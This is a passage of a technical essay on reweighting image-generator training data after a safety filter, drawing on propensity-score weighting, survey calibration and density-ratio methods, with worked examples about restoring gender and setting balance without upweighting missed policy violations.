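In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014) describe many possible targets with one formula. Each target is the original distribution multiplied by a function h(φ), which sets how much each kind of example should count. The weight on a selected unit is proportional to h(φ)/e(φ), where e(φ) is the propensity score, which for a filter is the keep rate P(keep | φ). They stress that the choice of h is not automatic and may involve scientific and policy considerations as well as statistical ones.

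In the table, v is the share of original images with features φ that violate the policy, and α is a minimum keep rate that the developer sets.

| Target for filtered data | Matching population in statistics | h | Weight, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained data as they are | Treated | e | 1 |
| Original data | Whole population | 1 | 1/e |
| Original data without violations | Eligible population | 1 − v | (1 − v)/e |
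| Named attributes only | Population with known totals | 1 | 1/e, with e calculated for each attribute |
| Good overlap, sharp limit | Trimmed | 1 if e > α, otherwise 0 | 1/e if e > α, otherwise 0 |
| Good overlap, gradual limit | Overlap | Highest at e = 1/2, zero at 0 and 1 | Bounded |

The original distribution is the easiest to restore, because the developer already has the data and doesn't need to label any of it. But restoring it makes the retained data more like what the filter removed, and in the example a fifth of the removed images are violations. The original mix of a web collection is also not obviously the right one. Rosenbaum, quoted by Li and colleagues, makes a similar argument about estimating treatment effects. The available data often do not represent any natural population, so he sees no compelling reason to estimate the effect for everyone in them.

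The original data without violations are closer to what a safety filter is meant to produce. Surveys have long distinguished between eligible units that don't respond and units outside the population. For example, *The effect of multiple weighting steps on variance estimation* (Valliant, 2004) describes a telephone survey of households in which some numbers belong to businesses and others to homes where nobody answers. The survey spreads the weight of eligible households that did not respond over those that did, but does not compensate for businesses. Reweighting toward the original data without violations would likewise compensate for harmless images that the filter removed, but not for violations.

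To build this target, the developer needs to identify harmless images among those removed, and a labelled sample is enough. If people label a random 5,000 of the 49,900 removed images, they should find about 4,000 harmless ones. Each stands for about ten, so the developer counts it ten times when adding it to the retained data. The combined data is the target set for the reweighting classifier. It contains the same 100 missed violations as the retained data and none of the 9,900 that the filter caught. Even with features that identify violations perfectly, each of the 100 now gets a weight of 950,100/990,100, or 0.96, instead of 95. If the labellers mistake one violation in a hundred for a harmless image, the weight rises to about 1.9, which does little harm.

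If the filter removed only violations, this target would be the retained data, and no reweighting would be needed. Improving the filter therefore leaves less for reweighting to correct. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that OpenAI took a step in this direction by making its filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

A more modest option is to restore the distribution of only specific attributes. Statistical offices often finish by adjusting their weights so that weighted totals match known figures for gender, age group or region, which Haziza and Beaumont call calibration. A developer can take such totals from the original captions. The weights stay close to one. By OpenAI's counts, captions with "woman" need only about 9% more weight than those with "man", so any violating images left in the data gain little weight. But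 the developer has to know which attributes to correct, and every other shift caused by the filter remains.

Developers also have to choose whether the target distribution includes violations. Some of the images of women that OpenAI's filters removed were sexual. Returning "woman" to its original frequency makes harmless images of women more common than they were originally, because they also replace the sexual ones. Leaving violations out of the target would restore women only to their original share of the harmless images. A developer that mainly wants to avoid under-representing women might prefer the first option, and one that wants an accurate picture of the harmless web might prefer the second.

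Neither of the two remaining targets restores all of the data. Trimming excludes every kind of image with a keep rate below some minimum. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from capping large weights, which keeps the original target and accepts some bias. In the example, trimming with a minimum of 5% would remove the 100 violations, which have a keep rate of 1%, if the features identify violations. A very low keep rate often indicates that the filter is working as intended.

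Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, make a similar point about medicine. Doctors never give some patients a certain treatment because it would harm them, so collecting more data won't supply treated patients of that kind. Matsouaka and Zhou leave such patients out of the target population instead of repairing the propensity scores. In a study of breastfeeding, for example, they consider it irrelevant what the effect would be on infants whose mothers cannot breastfeed. The comparison doesn't hold for harmless kinds of image that the filter nearly always mistakes for violations, perhaps medical photographs or classical nudes. Trimming excludes those too, although the developer would want them back.

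The usual trimming rule needs changing before a developer can use it. It commonly keeps only units with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because a medical study needs both treated and untreated patients of each kind. Li and colleagues cite an example in which this rule discarded 90% of the sample, and warn that the same happens when one group is much larger than the other. If a filter keeps 95% of the data, the upper limit would discard most of the images, because the filter rarely removes images of their kind. Liu and colleagues list one-sided rules, which set only a lower limit and suit a filter better.

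Overlap weights have the same defect in a gradual form. In a medical study, they target the patients doctors are most divided about, who are often the most interesting group. Among filtered images, they target the borderline cases. In the example, the bare-skin category has a keep rate of about one half and everything else has a keep rate of 1, so overlap weights would target only the bare-skin images and ignore the other 900,000.

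*Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) raises the further objection that the overlap population is not a well-defined group known in advance. The trimmed population has the same problem, because both depend on estimated propensity scores. *Targeted Learning for Externally Controlled Trials and Beyond* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by including the estimated score in its formula for the overlap population. A developer that targets either population cannot say what it is restoring until it has fitted a classifier, and refitting the classifier changes the target.

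## Choosing how smooth the reweighting classifier should be

After choosing a target, the developer has to decide how finely the reweighting classifier should distinguish between images. OpenAI was right to avoid a classifier that reproduces the filter, because it would give every retained image the same weight, as would a classifier that receives no features.

The useful classifiers lie between these extremes. OpenAI's post does not explain how to choose among them, and it reports no comparison between its classifier and a coarser or finer one.

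### One filter, three classifiers

Suppose a dataset has 500,000 images of women and 500,000 of men, and a tenth of each group shows someone at the beach. The filter removes 40,000 images of women, 35,000 of them at the beach, and 10,000 images of men, 7,500 of them at the beach. It keeps 950,000 images, so S = 0.95. The table gives the weights from a classifier that distinguishes only gender, one that distinguishes all four combinations of gender and setting, and one that reproduces the filter exactly.

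| Kind of image | Original | Retained | Gender only | Gender by setting | Exact filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women at the beach | 50,000 | 15,000 | 1.03 | 3.17 | 0.95 |
| Women elsewhere | 450,000 | 445,000 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Men at the beach | 50,000 | 42,500 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Men elsewhere | 450,000 | 447,500 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The weights have these effects on the mix:

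| | Original | Retained, no weights | Gender only | Gender by setting | Exact filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, as a share of all images | 50% | 48.4% | 50% | 50% | 48.4% |
| Beach, as a share of all images | 10% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 10% | 6.1% |
| Women, as a share of beach images | 50% | 26.1% | 27.3% | 50% | 26.1% |

The gender-only weights would pass a check like OpenAI's, which counted the words "woman" and "man" in captions. But women still make up only 27% of the beach images, so a model trained with these weights would probably draw mostly men when a user asks for a person at the beach. Beach images also become slightly rarer than they were without weights, because most of the remaining ones show men, and images of men have weights below one.

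The gender-by-setting weights correct all three shares by making 15,000 images of women at the beach count as 47,500. They leave the mix within each group as it was after filtering.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Engineers usually choose the classifier that best predicts held-out examples, which here is the one that reproduces the filter. A common measure of prediction is the c-statistic, or area under the ROC curve. Here it is the chance that a random original image gets a higher score than a random retained one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the gender-only classifier reaches 0.508, the gender-by-setting classifier 0.521 and the exact filter 0.525. No classifier can score higher than 0.525, because 95% of the original images are also in the retained data. The exact filter is useless for reweighting, but it scores 0.004 higher than the gender-by-setting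 classifier, which is the most useful.

Medical researchers have often cited a high c-statistic as evidence that a propensity score controls confounding, meaning differences between treated and untreated patients that also affect the outcome. Westreich, Cole and colleagues (2010) argue in *The role of the c-statistic in variable selection for propensity score models* that a high c-statistic is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling confounding.

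A simulation by Brookhart, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2006), in *Variable Selection for Propensity Score Models*, shows why. They simulated 1,000 studies of 500 people and 1,000 of 2,500 people, each with three variables: a confounder that affected both exposure to a drug and the outcome, a variable that affected only the outcome, and a variable that affected only the exposure. They fitted a separate propensity model for each combination of these variables and used it to estimate the drug's effect, which they had set at 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. The table gives six of the results for studies of 500 people.

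| Variables in the propensity model | c-statistic | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.59 | 0.039 |
| Exposure-only | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.046 |
| Confounder | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.032 |
| Confounder and outcome-only | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.022 |
| Confounder and exposure-only | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.044 |
| All three | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.031 |

The best model left out the exposure-only variable and had a c-statistic of 0.67. Adding that variable raised the c-statistic to 0.82 and the variance by about 40%, without reducing bias. Brookhart and colleagues adjusted for the score by regression and by grouping, not by weighting, so the exact numbers don't apply to reweighting.

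The exposure-only variable did more harm when it was alone in the model, raising the bias from 0.59 with no adjustment to 0.73. Statisticians call this bias amplification. It happens because, among people with the same value of the exposure-only variable, the omitted confounder accounts for more of the remaining variation in exposure. A simulation in *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* (2017) also found that bias could increase when a model included a strong predictor of treatment but no strong predictor of the outcome.

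The same thing can happen to filtered images. Suppose the reweighting classifier distinguishes beach images from others but not women from men. It gives beach images a weight of 1.65 and all others 0.96. Beach images regain their 10% share, but women's share of the whole dataset falls from 48.4% without weights to 47.5%, further from the target, because most of the beach images that survived the filter show men. This classifier has a c-statistic of 0.520, so a developer comparing c-statistics would prefer it to the gender-only classifier, at 0.508.

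*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* (2021) recommends including only variables that affect the outcome, and choosing them from knowledge of the subject instead of statistical association. This rule excludes very little for an image generator, because almost any visible feature affects its training loss. The developer therefore has to decide which attributes of the output matter. Gender and setting probably do. If the filter mistakes beige walls for skin, wall colour also predicts removal, but few users would notice a shortage of beige walls.

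The harm from an irrelevant feature depends partly on the amount of data. Brookhart and colleagues point out that variance shrinks as a study grows, while the bias from an omitted confounder remains. In studies of moderate size, they would therefore leave out a predictor of exposure only if they knew it was unrelated to the outcome. With hundreds of millions of images, the extra variance should matter mainly for rare subjects. However, more data does not prevent bias amplification. With 2,500 people instead of 500, the bias in their simulation still rose from about 0.60 to 0.73.

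### Stopping when balance is best

*To Balance or Not to Balance?* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2016) divides methods for estimating propensity scores into those that try to predict treatment as accurately as possible and those that try to balance the predictors between the groups. A popular compromise is to fit an ordinary predictive model but use balance to decide when to stop.

TWANG, a software package from the research organisation RAND, does this with boosted trees. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The model is smooth when it has few trees and can follow fine detail once it has thousands. Ridgeway, McCaffrey and colleagues explain in *Toolkit for Weighting and Analysis of Nonequivalent Groups* that the package converts the predictions into weights at each stage, measures the remaining differences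 between the groups, and keeps the stage with the smallest differences. By default it tries up to 10,000 trees. They note that adding complexity beyond a certain point typically makes balance worse. For a fixed filter, this must eventually happen, because a model that reproduces the filter brings back every imbalance.

In *Chasing Balance and Other Recommendations for Improving Nonparametric Propensity Score Models* (2017), Griffin, McCaffrey and colleagues tested whether stopping at the best balance gives more accurate estimates than stopping at the best prediction. For each scenario, they simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people, based on records of teenagers with drug problems. The two groups overlapped well in an easy comparison but differed greatly in a hard one, which compared young people who had abstained from drugs for a year with the rest. The errors below are for the average effect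 in the whole population, in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Rule for choosing the number of trees | Easy comparison | Hard comparison | Hard comparison, 86 irrelevant variables added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 0.022 | 0.505 | 0.628 |
| Best balance with the treated group | 0.025 | 0.327 | 0.390 |
| Best balance with the whole population | 0.023 | 0.226 | 0.291 |

Tuning for balance made no real difference in the easy comparison and more than halved the error in the hard one. The errors for balance are slightly optimistic because they come from whichever of four balance measures turned out to perform best. With the irrelevant variables added, the worst of the four still gave an error of only 0.305 when the target was the whole population. But when Griffin and colleagues tuned for balance with the treated group, which was the wrong target here, three of the four measures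 did worse than tuning for prediction. For a developer, this means measuring balance against the distribution it chose to restore. A classifier tuned to match the full original data may be a poor choice if the target leaves out violations.

Even the best weights left a large bias in the hard comparison, because the abstainers were too unusual to represent everyone.

Balance can also help choose the type of model. *Improving Propensity Score Weighting Using Machine Learning* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2010) compared logistic regression with several kinds of decision tree on simulated studies of 500 to 2,000 people with ten variables. Logistic regression did acceptably when the variables had curved effects on treatment, or when one variable's effect depended on the value of another. It fell short when both complications were moderate, and combinations of many trees, especially boosted ones,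 removed much more of the bias.

This bears directly on OpenAI's linear probe, which is a logistic regression on the numbers in an embedding. Suppose that in the beach example the probe receives one number for gender and one for setting, and can only add up their separate effects. The best fit gives these weights:

- women at the beach: 1.73
- men at the beach: 1.60
- women elsewhere: 1.00
- men elsewhere: 0.92

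Women's share of all images recovers to 49.4% and the share of beach images to 9.9%. Women still make up only 27.6% of the beach images, barely more than before, because the probe cannot give images of women at the beach a separate weight. Some of the hundreds of numbers in a CLIP embedding may well track this combination, but the developer has to check whether they do.

A simple model such as logistic regression can also produce extreme weights. In the most complex scenario of *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, the largest 5% of weights (about 12 people) added up to 82.3 with logistic regression, compared with 37.1 with boosted trees.

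Still, no type of model is always best. In *Should a Propensity Score Model be Super?*, Alam, Moodie and Stephens found that Super Learner, which combines the predictions of many models, did about as well as plain logistic regression on balance and error. They also note that it tends to overfit real data.

### The case for a flexible classifier

Statistical theory offers a serious argument for the opposite policy. *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects using the estimated propensity score* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2003) proved that weighting by a flexible estimate of the propensity score gives the smallest variance any well-behaved method can achieve in large samples, provided that the estimate becomes more flexible as the data grow. Weighting by the true score generally gives a larger variance. *Estimation of Causal Effects using Propensity Score Weighting* (Hirano and Imbens,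 2001) had already applied this kind of weighting to patients who did or did not receive a heart catheter. Brookhart and colleagues cite a related 1992 result by Robins, Mark and Newey that adding parameters to the exposure model never increases the variance in large samples and often reduces it.

Weights based on estimated selection probabilities can be more accurate than weights based on the true ones, because the estimates correct for chance imbalances in the sample. Suppose a survey selects each of 100 city households and 100 rural ones with probability 1/2, and by chance selects 60 city households and 40 rural ones. The true probability gives every selected household a weight of 2, so the city counts as 120 households and the country as 80. The probabilities estimated from the sample are 0.6 and 0.4, which give weights of 1.67 and 2.5, so both areas count as 100.

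The same reasoning can justify undersmoothing, which means fitting a model in more detail than the best prediction requires. Griffin and colleagues suspect that some overfitting helped their balance-tuned models in this way.

Rich models may also correct for variables that nobody listed. *Adjusting for Indirectly Measured Confounding Using Large-Scale Propensity Score* describes blood pressure drug studies that adjusted for about 60,000 variables from medical records. In the one database that included patients' blood pressure before treatment, the researchers left it out of the propensity model, and adjusting for the other variables nearly balanced it anyway. OpenAI's method is attractive for the same reason, since its embedding may capture subjects that nobody thought of.

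These arguments require overlap to hold however finely the data is divided. In medicine this is often plausible, since two very similar patients may see different doctors and so get different treatments. But as kinds of image are defined more narrowly, the share of each kind that a fixed filter keeps moves towards 0 or 1.

A developer that follows the theory and makes the classifier more flexible as data accumulate will first get extreme weights and eventually no correction at all. For example, the filter kept 15,000 of 50,000 images of women at the beach. Suppose a finer classifier divides the original 50,000 into two halves, one with a keep rate of 2% and the other with a keep rate of 58%. The 500 retained images in the first half each get a weight of 47.5, and the 14,500 in the second each get 1.64. The group regains its full share, but half of its weight comes from only 500 images. Suppose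 instead that the classifier separates the images more sharply, into a half that the filter removed entirely and a half of which it kept 60%. The removed half has no images left to upweight, so the group regains only half of its original share. With perfect separation, every retained image gets the same weight, 0.95, and the group's share stays where the filter left it.

Medical studies sometimes come close to this situation. *Concomitant acromioplasty is associated with enhanced structural healing* (2026) used Super Learner to predict which shoulder patients had an additional operation on the bone. The average predicted probability was 0.64 for patients who had the operation and 0.16 for the others, and about 28% of patients fell in the main range where the two groups overlapped. A second method separated the groups just as clearly, so the doctors' choices may really have been that predictable.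 Such separation in a medical study is a sign that the groups may not be comparable, but any sufficiently flexible classifier will find it when a filter uses a fixed threshold.

The large-scale studies support using a rich set of features, but the developer then needs another way to limit how much detail the classifier learns from them.

### Ways to control smoothness

Developers can make a classifier smoother in several ways, and can combine them. OpenAI combined a frozen embedding (one that stays fixed while the classifier trains) with a linear probe.

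| Control | Effect on the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen embedding | Images with similar embeddings get similar weights | Similarity depends on how someone else trained the embedding |
| Linear probe | Log-weights rise or fall steadily along each direction of the embedding | Misses combinations for which the embedding has no direction |
| Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients | All weights move towards one | Shrinks useful and harmful corrections together |
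| Early stopping | The classifier learns strong patterns and misses finer ones | The strongest pattern may be the violations themselves |
| Chosen attributes | All images with the same attributes get the same weight | Leaves other shifts uncorrected |

Most of these controls limit how complicated the classifier is, but not which subjects it responds to. When a filter targets sexual images, nudity is probably the best predictor of removal, so even a very simple classifier is likely to learn it early.

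Suppose a linear probe receives only the filter's score for each image, the scores follow a bell curve, and the filter removes the highest 5%. The exact weight is 0.95 for every retained image. The probe cannot represent the sudden change at the threshold, so it fits a gradual slope, with a weight of about 0.8 for images two standard deviations below the average score and about 1.2 for images just under the threshold. The probe does not reproduce the filter, as OpenAI intended, but it gives the most weight to the images that the filter came closest to removing, where missed violations are also likely to be most common.

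A developer can also flatten the weights after fitting. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, derived weights from CLIP without training a separate classifier. They wanted to favour images of a chosen subject, such as pets, so they weighted each training image by

exp(a × similarity),

where the similarity is between the embedding of the image and that of a short prompt, and a is a scale that CLIP learns in training. The learned scale is almost 100. At that value, a difference of 0.05 in similarity changes the weight by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Uchiyama and colleagues reduced a to 10, which lowers the factor to 1.65. They made this change because the larger weights caused numerical overflow, not because they had measured balance, and they expect that a larger scale would have worked better. For their purpose it might have,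 since favouring one subject strongly was the point. For restoring a filtered distribution, the scale is one more setting to choose by its effect on balance.

### Choosing a classifier

Before fitting anything, the developer should list the attributes that matter in the model's output, including combinations such as gender with setting or occupation, so that the results don't influence the list. Medical databases can contain thousands of candidate variables, too many for an expert to review. *Propensity Score-Based Approaches in High Dimension for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection* describes an algorithm that ranks them by how common they are and how strongly they are associated with both the exposure and the outcome. A developer could rank caption words and pairs of words in a similar way, by their frequency, how much the filter changed that frequency, and how much a shift would matter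 to users. The last criterion requires judgement, but it excludes attributes that users don't care about, such as beige walls.

The developer then fits a range of classifiers, from one that barely distinguishes between images to one that follows the filter closely. With boosted trees on a frozen embedding, the developer can save the model at many stages of a single fit, as TWANG does. With a linear probe, the developer can vary the regularization penalty. Weights based only on the named attributes are a useful comparison, because a more complicated classifier that does no better on those attributes is worth using only if it corrects something else.

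For each classifier, the developer then calculates the weights on held-out images, measures the gap between the weighted data and the target on each named attribute, and estimates the share of the weighted data that violates its policy. Suppose the original data in the beach example contain 10,000 violations, all beach images, and the filter missed 300 of them, 240 of women and 60 of men. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, among the three shares tracked earlier, and the weighted share of violations.

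| Classifier | Largest gap from the target | Violations, as a share of weighted data |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 23.9 | 0.032% |
| Gender only | 22.7 | 0.032% |
| Gender and setting, added separately | 22.4 | 0.054% |
| Gender by setting | 0 | 0.087% |
| Gender by setting, violations distinguished | 0 | 1% |
| Exact filter | 23.9 | 0.032% |

The two classifiers with no gap are equally balanced, but one has more than eleven times the violations of the other. With a limit of 0.1% on violations, the developer would reject the worse one and choose gender by setting. A limit of 0.05% would exclude both, so the developer would have to accept beach images in which nearly three quarters of the people are men, or find another way to reduce violations. Setting the limit before looking at the balance makes it harder to relax it later for a better result. If several classifiers pass with about the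 same balance, the smoothest is the safest choice because it had the least opportunity to learn which images violate the policy.

The developer picks the classifier that best balances the named attributes, so balance will look better on those attributes than on others. Keeping a few attributes out of the selection gives a fairer test.

The share of violations is hard to estimate from a random sample, because 5,000 retained images should contain only one or two. The 15,000 images of women at the beach contain 240 violations, so a sample of 5,000 from that group should contain about 80. These images also have the largest weights, so it makes sense to do most of the labelling there. The developer could have people review all 15,000 and remove the violations they find. If the reviewers caught all 240, the weighted share of violations would fall from 0.087% to less than 0.01%, below its level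 before weighting, and the gender-by-setting classifier would meet even the stricter limit.

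## Getting usable weights when the classifier is wrong

Even with well-chosen features, a classifier's probabilities contain errors, and converting the probabilities to odds makes some small errors large. If the correct probability of "original" for some kind of image is 0.95, its weight should be 19. A classifier that outputs 0.98 gives it a weight of 49, so these images end up with about two and a half times their original share. The same error of 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53, changes the weight only from 1 to 1.13.

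Training does little to discourage large errors in the weights. Predicting 0.98 where the correct probability is 0.95 multiplies the weight by 2.6, while predicting 0.59 where the correct probability is 0.50 multiplies it by 1.4, yet each error raises the average cross-entropy by about 0.016. The filter also leaves few images of the kinds it almost always removes, so errors on them barely affect the classifier's overall loss.

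### What a slightly wrong model can do

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated surveys in which half the people did not respond. The average answer was 210 in the population but 200 among respondents. Four variables determined the chance of responding and nearly all of the variation in the answers. The analyst saw only distorted versions of these variables. A logistic regression on the distorted versions produced scores that correlated at about 0.9 with the correct ones, and a standard test of the regression's functional form found nothing wrong in the sample they examined.

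They drew 1,000 samples of each size and weighted the respondents by the inverse of their estimated probability of responding.

| Model of who responds | People per sample | Root mean squared error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 3.86 | 2.43 |
| Slightly wrong | 200 | 8.35 | 3.32 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 1.81 | 1.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 1,000 | 12.10 | 2.80 |

Without any weights the error would be about 10, so on the first measure, weighting with the wrong model increased the error in the larger samples. The median error was much smaller because most samples gave reasonable estimates and only a few gave terrible ones.

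Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and traced the worst results to individual people. In one sample, a person received a weight of 17,068 when the correct weight was 38.7. In another, a person received 399 instead of 50.9. Leaving out those two samples reduced the variance of the simplest weighted estimate from 39,933 to 6,729, so they put little trust in the apparent increase in error with sample size. Still, more data does not correct a wrong model, and a dataset of hundreds of millions of images has many chances to contain one with an absurd weight.

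The two groups disagreed about using regression instead of weights. The most accurate method in the original simulation predicted the missing answers by regression, without weights, and its error was only 1.72 even with the distorted variables. Robins and colleagues suspected luck or a favourable choice of example. When they swapped the roles of respondents and nonrespondents, the error of regression rose to 5.2, compared with 4.0 for weighting. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, answered that they had fixed the criteria for their example in advance and had expected methods that combine weights with regression to win. But both groups warned against relying on extreme weights. Regression is of little use to a developer anyway, because it predicts an average, and training requires actual images.

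Some of the simpler repairs carry over to training data. Dividing the weights by their sum keeps every estimate within the range of the observed values. In the replication with samples of 1,000 and the wrong model, this reduced the error from about 204 to 11.5. Kang and Schafer reduced their error from 12.10 to 3.19 by sorting people into five groups by estimated probability and giving everyone in a group the same weight. They also nearly halved the error by replacing the logistic curve with one that is less sensitive to outliers.

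### Wrong models and poor overlap

A wrong model does the most damage when some kinds of unit are very unlikely to be selected. Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020), in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, simulated treatment studies with good, moderate and poor overlap, using distortions like those of Kang and Schafer. The table gives root mean squared errors for studies of 2,000 people. The trimmed weights exclude people with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9.

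| Overlap | Model | Inverse probability weights | Trimmed weights | Overlap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Correct | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Good | Badly wrong | 0.077 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Poor | Correct | 0.189 | 0.079 | 0.070 |
| Poor | Badly wrong | 0.409 | 0.072 | 0.070 |

The alternatives seem almost unaffected by a wrong model, but Zhou and colleagues measured each method against the effect in its own target population. With poor overlap, the true effect was 1.10 in the whole population and 1.38 in the population that overlap weights target. Using overlap weights to estimate the effect in the whole population would therefore give an error of about 0.3, which is larger than the error from inverse probability weights with a correct model and smaller than the error from the same weights with a badly wrong one.

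No method worked well when the model omitted an important variable. When the model left out a strong confounder and overlap was poor, the bias was 40% for inverse probability weights and 32% for overlap weights. Since overlap weights would target borderline images, a developer that wants to restore the original mix needs better inverse probability weights.

### Two ways to set up the classifier

OpenAI trained its reweighting classifier to distinguish original images from kept ones. A developer can instead train the classifier to distinguish kept images from removed ones. It then estimates the keep rate P(keep | φ) directly, and the weight is S/P(keep | φ). Both set-ups give the same weights if the classifier's probabilities are perfect.

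When the classifier's probabilities are imperfect, comparing original with retained data can give impossible weights. No correct weight is below S, but the formula c/(1 − c) can give any weight above zero. If S is 0.95, an output of 0.45 gives a weight of 0.82, which implies that the filter kept 116% of such images. In the earlier bell-curve example, the linear probe that received only the filter's score gave impossible weights of about 0.8 to some of the images that the filter scored as safest. Because the weights average one, weights that are too low for safe images make the weights too high for images near the filter's threshold. Comparing kept with removed images prevents weights below S, because the estimated probability that an image was kept never exceeds 1.

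Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they estimate how likely people are to join a volunteer sample. They often combine the volunteers with a properly drawn reference sample, fit a classifier to tell the two apart, and convert its output into a probability of taking part. Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky (2023), in *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples*, point out that such two-step methods can give probabilities above 1. Their remedy is to build the limit into the model and fit it in one step. For a filter, with equal samples of original and retained data, that means fitting

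c = S/(S + e(φ)),

where e(φ) is a logistic model of the keep rate. A developer can use this formula if it wants to keep OpenAI's sampling scheme.

Beresovsky and colleagues also describe a method that models participation directly and is optimal when the reference sample is the whole population. Survey statisticians seldom have a list of all nonparticipants and their characteristics, but a developer that stores its removed data has the equivalent for its filter. The direct method then amounts to comparing kept images with removed ones.

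Comparing kept with removed data directly is also less noisy. Suppose the filter keeps 86% of some kind of image. If the classifier is trained on 1,000 originals of this kind, each labeled as kept or removed, chance alone causes an error of about 1.3% in the weight. If the developer instead draws separate samples of original and retained data, with about 1,000 and 905 images of this kind, the error is about 4.6%.

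The main inconvenience is class imbalance. When a filter removes 5% of the data, kept images outnumber removed ones by 19 to 1, and a classifier that labels every image "kept" is right 95% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a useless measure, but imbalance does not by itself distort probabilities fitted by cross-entropy. To save computing time, the developer can train on every removed image and one in 19 of the kept ones, as long as it multiplies the fitted odds of "kept" by 19 afterwards. A fitted probability of 0.1 then becomes a keep rate of 0.68, which gives a weight of 1.4 instead of the 9.5 it would be without the correction.

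Neither set-up prevents weights that are far too large, since mistaking a keep rate of 0.05 for 0.02 still raises the weight from 19 to 47.5. But a small change in the formula limits the damage. Let o be the odds that the filter removes an image, (1 − e)/e, and let ō be the average of these odds over the retained data. Then use

weight = S + (1 − S) × o/ō.

When the keep rates are correct, this equals S/e. When they are wrong, the errors can misallocate only a share 1 − S of the total weight, which is 5% for a filter that keeps 95%. Kang and Schafer tested the equivalent method for surveys in an example where half the answers were missing, so errors could misallocate half the weight. With the wrong model and samples of 1,000, the method reduced the error from 12.10 to 7.29, but they didn't know whether the advantage would hold in general.

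### What calibration can fix

To check calibration, a developer groups held-out examples by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the share that came from the original data. If the two differ, the developer can recalibrate the classifier on other held-out examples.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the classifier's log-odds as its only input:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

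Each weight w then becomes eᵃ × wᵇ. If the classifier is overconfident, b is below 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, for example, a weight of 49 becomes 15 and a weight of 19 becomes 8.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the prediction rises. It merges neighbouring groups that violate this assumption. If the shares of original images in four equal-sized groups, ordered by prediction, are 0.48, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.70, it combines the second and third at 0.535. This can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs plenty of data at the extremes. If the top group happens to contain only original images, its probability becomes 1 and its weight infinite.

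Calibration is hardest to check where the weights are largest. Suppose a kind of image makes up 0.1% of the original data and has a correct weight of 19. A test set of 100,000 original and 100,000 retained images should contain about 100 originals of this kind and only five retained ones. If the classifier outputs 0.98 for these images instead of the correct 0.95, the developer would expect about two retained images rather than five, and chance could produce that difference. A calibration score averaged over the whole test set would not reveal the error either, since most images have probabilities near one half.

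Even perfect calibration does not guarantee balance. The gender-only classifier from the beach example is perfectly calibrated, because its predictions are right on average for each gender. But beach photos make up 10% of the original images of women and only 3.3% of the retained ones. Since every retained image of a woman gets the same weight, reweighting leaves that share at 3.3%.

Calibration within a named group is more useful. Suppose that among images of women at the beach that the classifier gives a probability c of being from the original data, the share from the original data is c. With equal-sized samples of original and retained images, the ratio of originals to retained images among them is c/(1 − c). This is also the weight, so the weighted count of retained images equals the count of originals. If this holds at every predicted probability, the group regains its original share.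 A developer should therefore check calibration separately for each attribute it wants to restore.

### When two datasets are easy to tell apart

A classifier that separates two datasets almost perfectly gives poor estimates of their density ratio. A ratio of 1,000 corresponds to a probability of 0.999 and a ratio of 10,000 to 0.9999, and telling these apart would take thousands of similar training examples. Hines and Miles report that researchers call this the density chasm problem, and they trace the term to a 2020 paper by Rhodes and colleagues.

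Rhodes and colleagues proposed telescoping, which Kimura and Hino describe as a divide-and-conquer method. It creates a chain of intermediate datasets between the two, estimates the ratio at each step, and multiplies the results:

p₀/p₄ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × (p₂/p₃) × (p₃/p₄).

A ratio of 10,000 becomes the product of four ratios of 10. Each corresponds to a probability of 0.91, which a classifier can learn from far fewer examples. Errors also multiply, so overestimating each ratio by 10% makes the final ratio 46% too high.

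Later estimators change the data or the features instead. A 2021 method by Choi and colleagues uses an invertible generative model to map both datasets into a space where they lie closer together. Because the map is invertible, it doesn't change the density ratio.

A safety filter that removes 5% of the data leaves most images in both the original and retained sets, so the chasm is limited to the few kinds of image that the filter nearly always removes. A developer could build a chain for these by tightening the filter's threshold in stages, though telescoping cannot help once no images of a kind remain. A more common cause of a chasm is a target sample that comes from a different crawl or was processed differently. If one set has smaller files or stronger compression, the classifier may learn that difference and assign weights unrelated to the filter.

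### Solving for balance directly

Instead of fitting probabilities and hoping that the weights balance the data, a developer can choose weights that balance it by construction. Hainmueller's entropy balancing, from 2012, finds the most even weights that do so. With n retained images, K features and a target average mₖ for each feature, the problem is to minimise

Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

subject to

(1/n) Σ wᵢ = 1 and (1/n) Σ wᵢ φₖ(xᵢ) = mₖ for k = 1, …, K.

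The quantity being minimised is lowest when all weights equal one, so the weights depart from one only as far as balance requires. The solution always has the form

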